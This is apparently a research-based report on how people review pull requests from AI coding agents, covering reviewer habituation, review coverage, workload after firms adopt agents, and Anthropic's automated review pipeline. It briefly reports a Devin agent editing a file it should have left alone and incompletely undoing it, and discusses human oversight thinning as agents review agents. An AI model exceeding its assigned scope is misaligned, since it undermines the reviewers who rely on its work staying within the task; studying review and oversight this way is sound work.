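Counting comments also misses the cases where lack of knowledge does the most harm. A reviewer who has never heard of rootedParentOf can't suggest using it, and may approve the change without comment, just as they would a change that needed no outside knowledge.

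Because of this outside knowledge, two diffs of the same length can take very different amounts of time to review. The earlier formula for the share inspected counted only S, the lines in the change. If the reviewer also has to read K lines of surrounding code, a full inspection at v lines an hour takes

T = (S + K) / v

hours. Take two invented changes of 24 lines each and a reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour. The first corrects spelling on the shop's help pages. It needs no context, so K is zero and the reviewer finishes in about five minutes. The second adds the new payment reminder. To judge it, the reviewer has to find out how the shop records payments, schedules the first reminder and handles disputed bills. If that means reading another 276 lines, the inspection takes an hour. Each new line might be correct by itself, and the shop could still demand money from customers who have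 disputed their bills, because the agent did not use an existing function that excludes them.

A long diff can also need less inspection than its length suggests. If an agent renames a field in 600 places, the reviewer can search for the old name, run the build and read a few examples. A 24-line change to the code that decides who may issue refunds probably deserves more time than the rename, even from a reviewer who knows the surrounding code, because a mistake could be expensive.

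K depends on both the reviewer and the change. A developer who wrote the invoicing code may already know about disputed bills and need to read nothing more. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues warn that when an agent writes code and then repairs it, no person gains that experience. If this happens often, reviewers could need more time for later changes to the same code, even if the diffs stay the same length.

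## Do people review agent pull requests less closely over time?

Reviewers may read pull requests from agents like Copilot or Devin less closely as they learn what to expect. Two 2026 studies looked for such changes on GitHub and seem to disagree. One found that individual reviewers approved agents' work more often and commented less as they gained experience. The other found that far fewer agent pull requests were merging without any human review.

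### The same reviewers, early and late

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the AIDev dataset to follow 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025, writing 11,429 reviews in total. The researchers compared each person's later reviews with their earlier ones, because the overall approval rate would rise if strict reviewers left and lenient ones arrived, even if nobody changed their habits.

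The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change. When the researchers divided the reviews into tenths by experience, the rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the lowest tenth to the highest. This rise is larger because it compares the two ends of the same gradual trend.

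| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates look low because they are shares of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer may comment several times, without approving or rejecting the pull request, before approving it. There were about 3.6 reviews for every approval in the first tenth and 2.4 in the last. Some of the rise could therefore come from agents' changes needing fewer rounds of discussion, rather than from reviewers approving work they would once have rejected.

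Reviews also arrived later, with the median time from opening a pull request to its review rising from 3.9 hours in the first halves to 13.5 in the second. That includes waiting time, so it doesn't show that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time actively inspecting each change. The longer queues are plausible, but the data don't measure active reading time.

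The researchers infer that reviewers inspected less closely mainly from their comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers argue that people whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as deeply, so they take the drop in comments as a sign of habituation, similar to the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts. This argument is weak because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on.

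### What changed in the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up study, examined whether the comments had become less careful as well as less frequent. It scored 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers on four features: how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the wording was, how often the comment referred to specific code, and whether it asked a question or proposed an action. None of these declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. The average length hardly changed either, at 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers were apparently writing fewer comments of much the same kind.

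The researchers then tried sentence embeddings. A language model turns each comment into a list of 384 numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. For each reviewer, they averaged the lists for the early comments and for the late ones, then measured the distance between the two averages. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled the same person's comments at random. So individual reviewers' comments had changed, but in different directions.

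This drift may have little to do with how carefully people review. Comments from the same week often concern the same feature, so a reviewer who moved on to another part of the program would also show a gap between early and late comments. The drift is also hard to detect. A classifier that used embeddings to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's comments had an F1 score of 0.74, only slightly better than the 0.71 from answering "later" every time. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how often comments referred to specific code, so monitoring the wording would probably give a team little early warning.

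The follow-up did confirm the rise in approval, which its authors describe as small overall.

### More agent pull requests get a human review

Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, measured whether anyone had reviewed a change at all. They collected pull requests from 2,860 repositories with at least ten stars and work by both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for pull requests written by people. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13%. The median project reviewed nearly all of its merged pull requests in every month, so a minority of projects produced most of the trend.

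The share of agent pull requests that got no review depended heavily on the type of change. It was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human pull requests, it ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to the automated checks. The researchers suggest that projects decide which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. Tests may seem safe because customers never run them, though a bad test can let later mistakes through.

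Agents' pull requests also began to merge more slowly. Their median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the human median rose from about five hours to eight. Agents' pull requests still merged roughly three times as fast as human ones and drew less discussion. About half (50.2%) had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones, and 27.8% received more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines, compared with 34.5% of human ones.

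Some of the improvement in coverage could come from the way researchers identify agents. Agarwal and colleagues rely on signs such as account and branch names, so they count agent work without those signs as human. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined 349,156 pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks, and found 2.6 with undisclosed agent work for every one with disclosed agent work. If the developers who merged agents' work unread moved to tools that leave fewer signs, the recorded no-review rate would fall without anyone reviewing more.

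Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't contradict the findings on habituation. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a pull request had a reviewer. Yu and colleagues measured what individual reviewers did, so the habituation data exclude pull requests that nobody reviewed. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025 and much of the fall in unreviewed merges came later.

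People could inspect more agent code overall even if each reviewer inspects less of what they are given. Suppose the share of merged agent pull requests with a human reviewer rose from 50% to 88%, and each reviewer read 22% less, matching the drop in comments. The average amount of reading per pull request would still rise by about 37%, because 0.88 × 0.78 is 0.69, compared with 0.50 before. Reviewers would have to read about 43% less to cancel out the wider coverage. This is only a rough illustration, because comments are a poor measure of reading and the studies cover different projects.

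Requiring a person to review every agent pull request might even make each review shallower, because it adds to reviewers' load. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. In this theory, people review less deeply when they have more to review or when the code looks polished, and more deeply when they are sceptical about AI. Shallow reviews also give people less practice, which makes them worse at later ones. These claims still need testing, since they come from what programmers say about review and not from measurements of it.

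### Whether the person who invoked the agent is a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at who reviewed each merged pull request. The figures below are averages across projects for the whole period. The share of pull requests with no human review is higher than the 12% above because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
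|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

How much independent review agent pull requests get depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author, and a comment from that developer is not independent review. Adding the last two rows then gives independent review for 25.4% of agent pull requests, about half the 48.0% for human ones. If the agent is the author, the developer's comments are independent review. Including the 40.1% then raises the agents' total to 65.5%, over a third more than the human figure.

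A developer who typed a one-line request and came back to an unfamiliar diff is in much the same position as a reviewer. One who planned the change with the agent and corrected it along the way is closer to an author, and may miss the same problems the agent missed. Both developers wanted the change, which is a good reason for a team to require someone else's approval.

Other researchers' figures depend on similar choices. The 61.4% figure in the previous section, from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), is the share of agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset with no recorded review by anyone. Nearly 23% had been reviewed only by agents, so 84% in total had no recorded human review. This is much higher than Agarwal and colleagues' rate, partly because Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone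 inspected and approved it.

The difference between agent and human pull requests almost disappears in repositories that had both, where 69.9% of agent pull requests and 69.2% of human ones had no recorded human review. The reviews themselves differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, people were the only reviewers on 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans'. About 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

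This makes comment counts hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from popular Python projects. The agent pull requests averaged 2.24 comments and the human ones 1.54, although the median was one for both. Pull requests from four of the five agents averaged more comments than human ones, and the difference was statistically significant for Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Codex's pull requests drew significantly fewer.

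More comments don't necessarily mean more human attention, because agents comment too. In the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent pull requests. Even a longer exchange with a human reviewer may only mean that the reviewer had to repeat a request. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on code written by agents than on code written by people. Yet conversations about code led to related changes more often when both the author and the reviewer were human.

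### Whether reviewers had learned that the agents' work was good

The main alternative to habituation is that reviewers became more approving because they had learned from experience that the agents' work was good. They may have distrusted it at first. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents said that they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, though they reported checking both in similar ways. Yu and colleagues' early figures are consistent with such distrust, since agents' approval rate in January 2025 was about seven percentage points below people's. By June it was about ten points above. Unless the agents were getting easier tasks, the loss of initial distrust can't fully explain that rise.

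Yu and colleagues rule out some explanations for the rise better than others. They compared each reviewer's later reviews with that same reviewer's earlier ones, which controls for turnover among reviewers. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so smaller changes don't explain the rise, but the changes could have become simpler without getting shorter.

Reviewers are also unlikely to have become more lenient towards everyone, because approval of human pull requests in the same repositories did not rise. The first paper reports that it fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, and the follow-up describes no clear direction. This comparison uses monthly groups of reviewers, because only 26 people had done enough reviews to be compared individually over time. Some of the pull requests labelled as human were also the work of bots or agents. Yu and colleagues used 6,618 human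 pull requests. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 from AIDev's human sample for this reason, which left 5,574. Those last two numbers add up to 6,618, so the two teams apparently started from the same set, and about 16% of it was mislabelled.

The researchers also checked whether the rise came from a single agent that had improved. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for Codex, Copilot and Devin, but this group included only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. In the larger group of repeat reviewers, approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's increase was clearly above zero. Every agent they analysed individually received updates during 2025, so all of them could have improved.

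Yu and colleagues estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for each reviewer. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did, which suggests that the rise in approval was not simply due to new versions of the agents. The two effects are hard to separate, however, because a reviewer's count of past reviews can only go up over time. Approval may also rise with experience because the code improves, rather than because reviewers check it less closely. Many reviewers invoke the agents whose work they review, and with practice they may write clearer instructions and choose more suitable tasks.

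Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe two pull requests that show how hard it is to tell whether review has become less close. Early in one project's use of Devin, the agent edited a file it should have left alone. The reviewer told it not to, found that it hadn't fully undone the edit, and merged the pull request only after further revisions. Much later, the same reviewer merged another Devin pull request with little discussion after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. Devin or the instructions may have improved, or the reviewer may have been checking less closely.

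Evidence on quality is mixed. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faulty lines. They divided each project's time with agents into quarters, and in every quarter agent pull requests were no more likely than human ones to have introduced a bug. The agents' rate fell significantly between the second quarter and the third, which supports the idea that their work improved. But bugs introduced later had less time to be found before data collection ended, which could explain some of the fall. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' merged work needed more repairs than people's. They also cite a study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but the changes to agents' code were more often corrections.

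The share of agents' pull requests that eventually merged hardly changed in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, from 65.4% in the first quarter to 67.7% in the last. Their sample differs from Yu and colleagues', but the steady merge rate fits the possibility that agents' changes needed fewer rounds of review better than it fits a large drop in standards.

### What a study with known defects would add

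An approval rate mixes the quality of the code with the reviewer's ability to spot its faults. Suppose that a share q of pull requests contains a serious defect, and that reviewers catch a share d of those and approve everything else. The approval rate A and the share M that reviewers approve despite a defect are then

A = 1 − qd and M = q(1 − d).

In this invented example, the approval rate rises from 70% to 80% for two different reasons:

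| Situation | Defective (q) | Defects caught (d) | Approved (A) | Approved with a defect (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 75% | 70% | 10% |
| Later, if the agents improved | 27% | 75% | 80% | 7% |
| Later, if reviewers read less | 40% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The last two rows look the same to someone who sees only the approvals, but three times as many defects get through in one as in the other. Yu and colleagues suggest in the follow-up that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test. In the formula, A and M together give the share of defects that reviewers catch, which is (1 − A)/(1 − A + M). But researchers can count only the defects that somebody has found, so they would underestimate M and overestimate the share that reviewers catch.

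Researchers who plant the defects themselves know q and can measure d directly. They could give reviewers faults of similar difficulty early and late in a long series of pull requests and see whether the share caught falls. In their eye-tracking experiment, Khojah and colleagues planted faults such as wrong variables and function calls but did not score whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time on labelled code helped. Each session also lasted only an hour, which is short for studying a habit that may take months to form.

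Anthropic's test with dangerous commands came closer to measuring whether people review less carefully over time, but it could not separate fatigue from differences between the testers. A study of pull requests could separate the two by randomly assigning how many harmless changes each person reviews before the first planted fault.

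## Review workload after firms and developers adopt agents

A reviewer who keeps reading at the same speed will fall behind if colleagues start producing several times as much code. Economists have tried to measure how much more code people write with AI tools and what then happens to it. Their figures imply that the average pull request grew, with estimates ranging from about 6% to sevenfold depending on whom they studied.

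### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of AI use. The data cover more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026, and three generations of tools: completions, coding agents that work alongside the developer, and background agents.

People often take up a tool when they are about to write a lot of code anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with someone from one year earlier who had been about as active over 12 weeks. Going back a year avoids comparing adopters with people who were already using AI privately. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The matching still can't rule out that some people adopted an agent because they were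 starting a large project that week.

The effects shrink at each step from writing code to releasing it:

| What developers produced | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Each kind of tool, taken separately, raised lines of code far more than releases. Completions raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. Agents working alongside the developer raised lines by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

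### How much the pull request grew

Demirer and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how much the unit of approval has grown. There were 17.3 times as many lines and 2.5 times as many pull requests, so the number of lines per pull request was about seven times as high (17.3/2.5). For agents working alongside the developer, it was about five times as high (8.41/1.65).

Most of the growth in pull request size is within files. Files per pull request rose by a factor of about 1.6 (3.9/2.5), while lines per file rose by a factor of about 4.4. A reviewer would therefore have somewhat more files to open and far more to read in each.

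A reviewer would need seven times as long to inspect the same share of a pull request seven times the size. At 300 lines an hour, reading Google's median change would take five minutes, and reading one seven times as large would take 34.

However, a ratio of two averages can differ a lot from the change in a typical pull request's size. Suppose ten developers each open ten pull requests of 100 lines a month. One of them adopts an agent and starts writing 61,000 lines a month, still in ten pull requests, while the other nine change nothing. The group now writes seven times as many lines in the same number of pull requests, but 90 of its 100 pull requests are the same size as before.

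Many lines also never pass through a pull request. Someone working alone on a public project can add commits directly to the main code, and agents make it easy to start such projects. Commits also include code that an agent later replaced, which the final diff leaves out. The sevenfold figure is therefore probably too high for code that other people review, though the data don't show by how much.

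Producing more code also increases the total time needed for review. Google's developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. If everyone on a team wrote 17.3 times as many lines and reviewers read all of them at the old speed, each person would need about 52 hours a week for review. Even if the estimate is several times too high for a working team, reviewers must skip much of the extra code or read it faster.

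### Why more code led to few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. A pull request, for example, needs commits and work to check and integrate them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is high, a team with plenty of code can manage with little checking. If it is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

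If the amount of code reaching a stage grows by a factor A and the effort at that stage stays fixed, the stage's output grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity and θ is how strongly output depends on incoming code. A θ of 0.5, an invented value, means that 1% more code by itself raises output by about 0.5%. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3, so doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is about the limit. With σ at 1, ten times as much code would more than triple output.

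The human effort in the model includes design and coordination, so the 0.25 is not a measurement of code review. The model also assumes from the start that agents' work is useless until someone has reviewed it, except where no review is needed. Releases may also lag because people start projects that nobody needs. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. The small rise in releases therefore doesn't show that reviewers were holding code back.

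### What happened to review inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence on review. Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, which makes software that companies use to monitor their engineering teams. The records include pull requests, calendars and Jira issues (entries in a widely used task tracker). Firms adopted agents at different times, partly because legal approval and security checks take longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted agents with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all.

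Earlier coverage of the study describes its August 2026 version, which had 718 firms and data up to March. The 14 November version has 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and data up to August. The software blogger Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
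| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira issues resolved | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

Chen and Stratton's estimate of the growth in finished work is still changing. In August, they could rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, but by November their central estimate was above 12%. Agents may have improved over the extra months, or firms may have learned to use them better. In both versions of the paper, finished work grew much less than code did.

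The average pull request grew by only about 6% in either version, again calculated by dividing lines by pull requests. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, describes pull request size as flat and reports that the number of changes requested per pull request nearly doubled. Chen and Stratton themselves write that a larger share of code updates needed revision.

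After firms adopted agents, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. There were more pull requests and more comments on each, so the total number of comments rose by almost 90%. About 79% of the firms used AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. These results suggest that companies weren't simply approving agents' code unread, since that should have led to quick approvals with few comments.

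Chen and Stratton also estimate that the firms spent 22.7% less labour on coding and 43.4% more on review. The rise in review labour almost exactly matches the 44% rise in lines of code, so review labour per line stayed about the same. In the earlier formula, t grew roughly in step with S, so the share inspected need not have fallen. The match could be partly coincidence, since both numbers are estimates. Some of the extra labour must also have gone on rereading changes that reviewers had sent back, which would leave less for reading each change the first time.

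Reviewers can request changes more often while catching a smaller share of defects. Suppose 20% of pull requests have a serious defect and reviewers catch half of them, so they send back 10% of all pull requests. If agents raise the defective share to 60% and reviewers catch only a third, they send back 20%, but the share of all pull requests approved with a serious defect rises from 10% to 40%.

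Chen and Stratton found that the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. This counts against Woodruff's claim that most teams using AI turn review into a rubber stamp, which he had made two days earlier and withdrew after reading the paper. He kept two reservations. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and the number of bug reports is a poor measure of serious outages, on which the study has no data.

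Longer approval times partly reflect a shortage of people who know the code. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A junior engineer interviewed by the researchers worked on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague had time to look about once a week. This delay does not measure how closely the colleague reads. An engineer at another firm said that, after outages, the firm began requiring senior staff to approve AI-generated code. Rules like this would lengthen reviews even if the code were no worse.

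Slow review gives companies a strong reason to do less of it. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that companies will speed up review by having a model approve more changes, which would reduce the time to approval just as effectively as making the changes easier for people to understand.

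At least one company has replaced some of its human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a firm whose management told developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found human review becoming more common in the public repositories they studied. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company later began approving some changes automatically. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging. The study's limited data on reverts and follow-up fixes showed no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

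### Why estimates of pull request size differ

Other sources report much more growth in pull request size than Chen and Stratton do. Swarmia, which sells engineering analytics, has reported that the median size nearly doubled. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Faros AI, another analytics vendor, covering more than 10,000 developers. In teams that used AI heavily, the average pull request was 154% larger and review took 91% longer. If all of that time were spent reading, reviewers would spend about three quarters as long on each line as before (1.91/2.54). Vendors have an interest in showing that teams need their products to manage AI, which is a reason to check how they made the comparison.

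The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A few enormous pull requests can raise an average without affecting the median, which could explain some of Faros's figure but not Swarmia's. Chen and Stratton measure what happens to a whole firm after it adopts agents, including the work of people who rarely use them. At the company that told its developers to double their output, pull requests written with AI had about 56% more changed lines than others, with medians of 66 and 41. If 30% of a firm's pull requests grew by that much and the rest stayed the same, the firm's average would rise by only about 17%.

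Vendors' figures may also include changes that would have happened anyway. Chen and Stratton subtract the trend at firms without agents, but a simple year-over-year comparison does not. Awan (2026) found in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers began working with agents, but the same thing happened in repositories without agent activity. Comparing heavy users with light users has a different weakness, because the teams that adopt AI most eagerly may already have been writing larger code changes.

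Companies also constrain pull requests in ways that public GitHub projects may not. A company can set a size limit, and an employee who opens a 2,000-line pull request has to persuade a colleague to read it, while someone working alone on a public project has no colleague to persuade. This probably explains much of the gap between the sevenfold growth implied by Demirer and colleagues' figures and the 6% implied by Chen and Stratton's. It also suggests that pull request size depends on a team's habits as well as on what its tools can produce.

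### What reviewers say about the extra work

Activity records can't show whether reviewers feel able to do the job properly. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there, though they describe the company they studied only as a large multinational. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, at least twice the Google figure from before AI. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the survey went only to people who had recently commented on code.

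More than half of those who could compare (56%) said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews since people started writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. The survey also asked about particular problems:

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
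| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| A pull request merged before the respondent could review it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The last difference is not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that colleagues were bypassing reviewers more often. The reviewers mainly complained that they could not give each change the attention they thought it needed. This is compatible with Chen and Stratton's finding that companies spend more time on review, because a reviewer can spend more time reviewing overall and still spend less than they would like on each pull request.

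Descriptions seem to have improved while authors' understanding got worse. Awan likewise found that descriptions became 76.8% longer after developers started working with agents, with no such increase in the comparison repositories. A model can write a clear description of code that the author has never read. One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study complained that, when asked about a choice, authors would answer, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

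If the author hasn't read the code, the reviewer is the first person to inspect it. In the older process that Sadowski and colleagues described at Google, the author checked the diff before a colleague saw it. So even if the reviewer reads as much as before, the code gets one fewer human reading. The reviewer also can no longer use the author's record as a shortcut. One interviewee used to review less rigorously when the author had a good record, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

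The survey doesn't fully support the interviewees' harsher remarks about authors. Several interviewees were frustrated by mistakes that the author could have caught, but survey respondents reported no significant change in how often they found such mistakes, and said that authors ignored their comments less often than before. Newman and colleagues deliberately interviewed mostly heavy reviewers, who may see more of the worst cases. The survey also has weaknesses, since only about 9% of those invited gave usable responses and the comparisons rely on people's memories of how review used to be.

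Some faults in AI-written code are hard to find even with enough time. In one case from the interviews, an agent fixed the problem it was given but introduced another that would have affected how nearly all users viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the code was merged. Respondents said, by 40% to 26%, that subtly incorrect code had become more common. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking agent code, and 55% had trouble reviewing large or multi-file changes.

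Reviewers have responded partly by changing what they check. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% agreed that their reviews now focus more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools had already dealt with minor issues. Others had moved to design questions because they no longer had time for the details. Wu and colleagues found that 69% of developers thought line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. When reviewing agents' code, 63% compared the result with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff. A reviewer who checks the design may catch a serious mistake that a line-by-line reader would miss, but will probably overlook a wrong variable name.

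AI review tools had not solved the workload problem. Among respondents who had personally used AI for review and were asked about its effects, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools, so this difference doesn't mean that the tools make matters worse. Only 25% used AI to decide which changes within a pull request to read first, although that is one of the more direct ways to use limited reading time well.

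LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, found similar pressure in a smaller survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of the 377 respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written.

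## Anthropic's review process and Claude Ship: approving a policy instead of each change

The team that builds Claude Code faced the same shortage of review time and moved most of the reading to software. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) explains how the team decides which changes still need a person. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which lets other companies set up a similar process. A customer writes a policy file and software applies it to each pull request, so whoever approves the file is partly approving changes that nobody has written yet.

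### From the author's machine to a release

Review starts before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags common mistakes), and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the conversation that produced it.

Once the pull request is open, automated checks run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents, called verifiers, vote on each finding, and those that pass the vote appear on the pull request in order of severity. Claude does a separate security review. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

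The vote mainly removes false alarms. Suppose three verifiers decide by majority vote and each is right 80% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, the vote keeps about 90% of the real bugs and 10% of the false alarms. If they all make the same mistakes, three verifiers are no better than one. The vote also can't recover a bug that none of the first agents reported.

A classifier then reads the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. An agent's approval never counts toward that number. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a response to the team's post, the software blogger paddo (2026) writes that a person must always approve changes to some files, including those for billing and the automatic updater.

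An approved change joins a merge queue, which repeats the checks with the change applied to the latest main code, because two changes that pass separately can fail together. New features start behind a flag, a switch that turns them on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use them first, then customers on the early release channel, then everyone else. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can fix the fault, switch off the flag or revert the change.

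One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, so the AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns past incidents into test cases. paddo reports that the team drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that does not improve the score on these tests.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved and no rise in reverts or incidents. That human can be the author, so a change can meet the goal without independent human review. The author may not have written the code either. According to Willison, by July Claude Tag, which takes requests in Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

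### More changes, and a smaller share reverted

In Anthropic's main repository, the number of changes landing each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. If each were the size of Google's median change, 24 lines, reading them all at 300 lines an hour would have taken 200 hours a day in May (25 people reading full-time) and 2,400 in September (300 people). Anthropic's changes may be larger or smaller than Google's, but people would struggle to keep up at any plausible size.

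Between June and September, the number of pull requests merged in Claude Code's own repository more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

The fall is good evidence that faster merging did not lead to a wave of obvious failures. The team had also made reverting easier, which should if anything have raised the share. But the share can fall without any improvement in the code or the review, if the extra changes are easier ones. Suppose developers revert 1% of easy changes and 5% of hard ones:

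| Invented example | Easy changes | Hard changes | Reverts | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 50 | 50 | 3 | 3% |
| September | 200 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.8% |

The share of changes reverted falls by 40% and the number of changes more than doubles, although hard changes fail as often as before. Such a shift toward small repairs is plausible because agents make them easy, and comparing reverts among changes of the same risk level would test for it.

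Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed, such as undiscovered security holes, and may miss those that developers handled by switching off a flag or making a new change. Changes merged in September had little time to fail before the post appeared on 15 October, which matters unless the team counted reverts over a fixed period after each merge.

The team partly addresses this by also tracking incidents. Wang and co-authors argue that if less reviewing leads to more repairs, the team has only moved the human work elsewhere. That is the right thing to watch, though both measures change only after a fault has caused trouble.

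### From "still a human call" to Claude Approvals

In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a reviewer that would only comment on pull requests, not approve them, because approval was "still a human call". In June, Fortune (2026) reported, based on remarks by Claude Code creator Boris Cherny, that Claude reviewed code at Anthropic but a human still approved it. In July, the team still reviewed critical changes by hand but relied more on automated review for the outer layers of the product. By October, its classifier could exempt a change from human approval.

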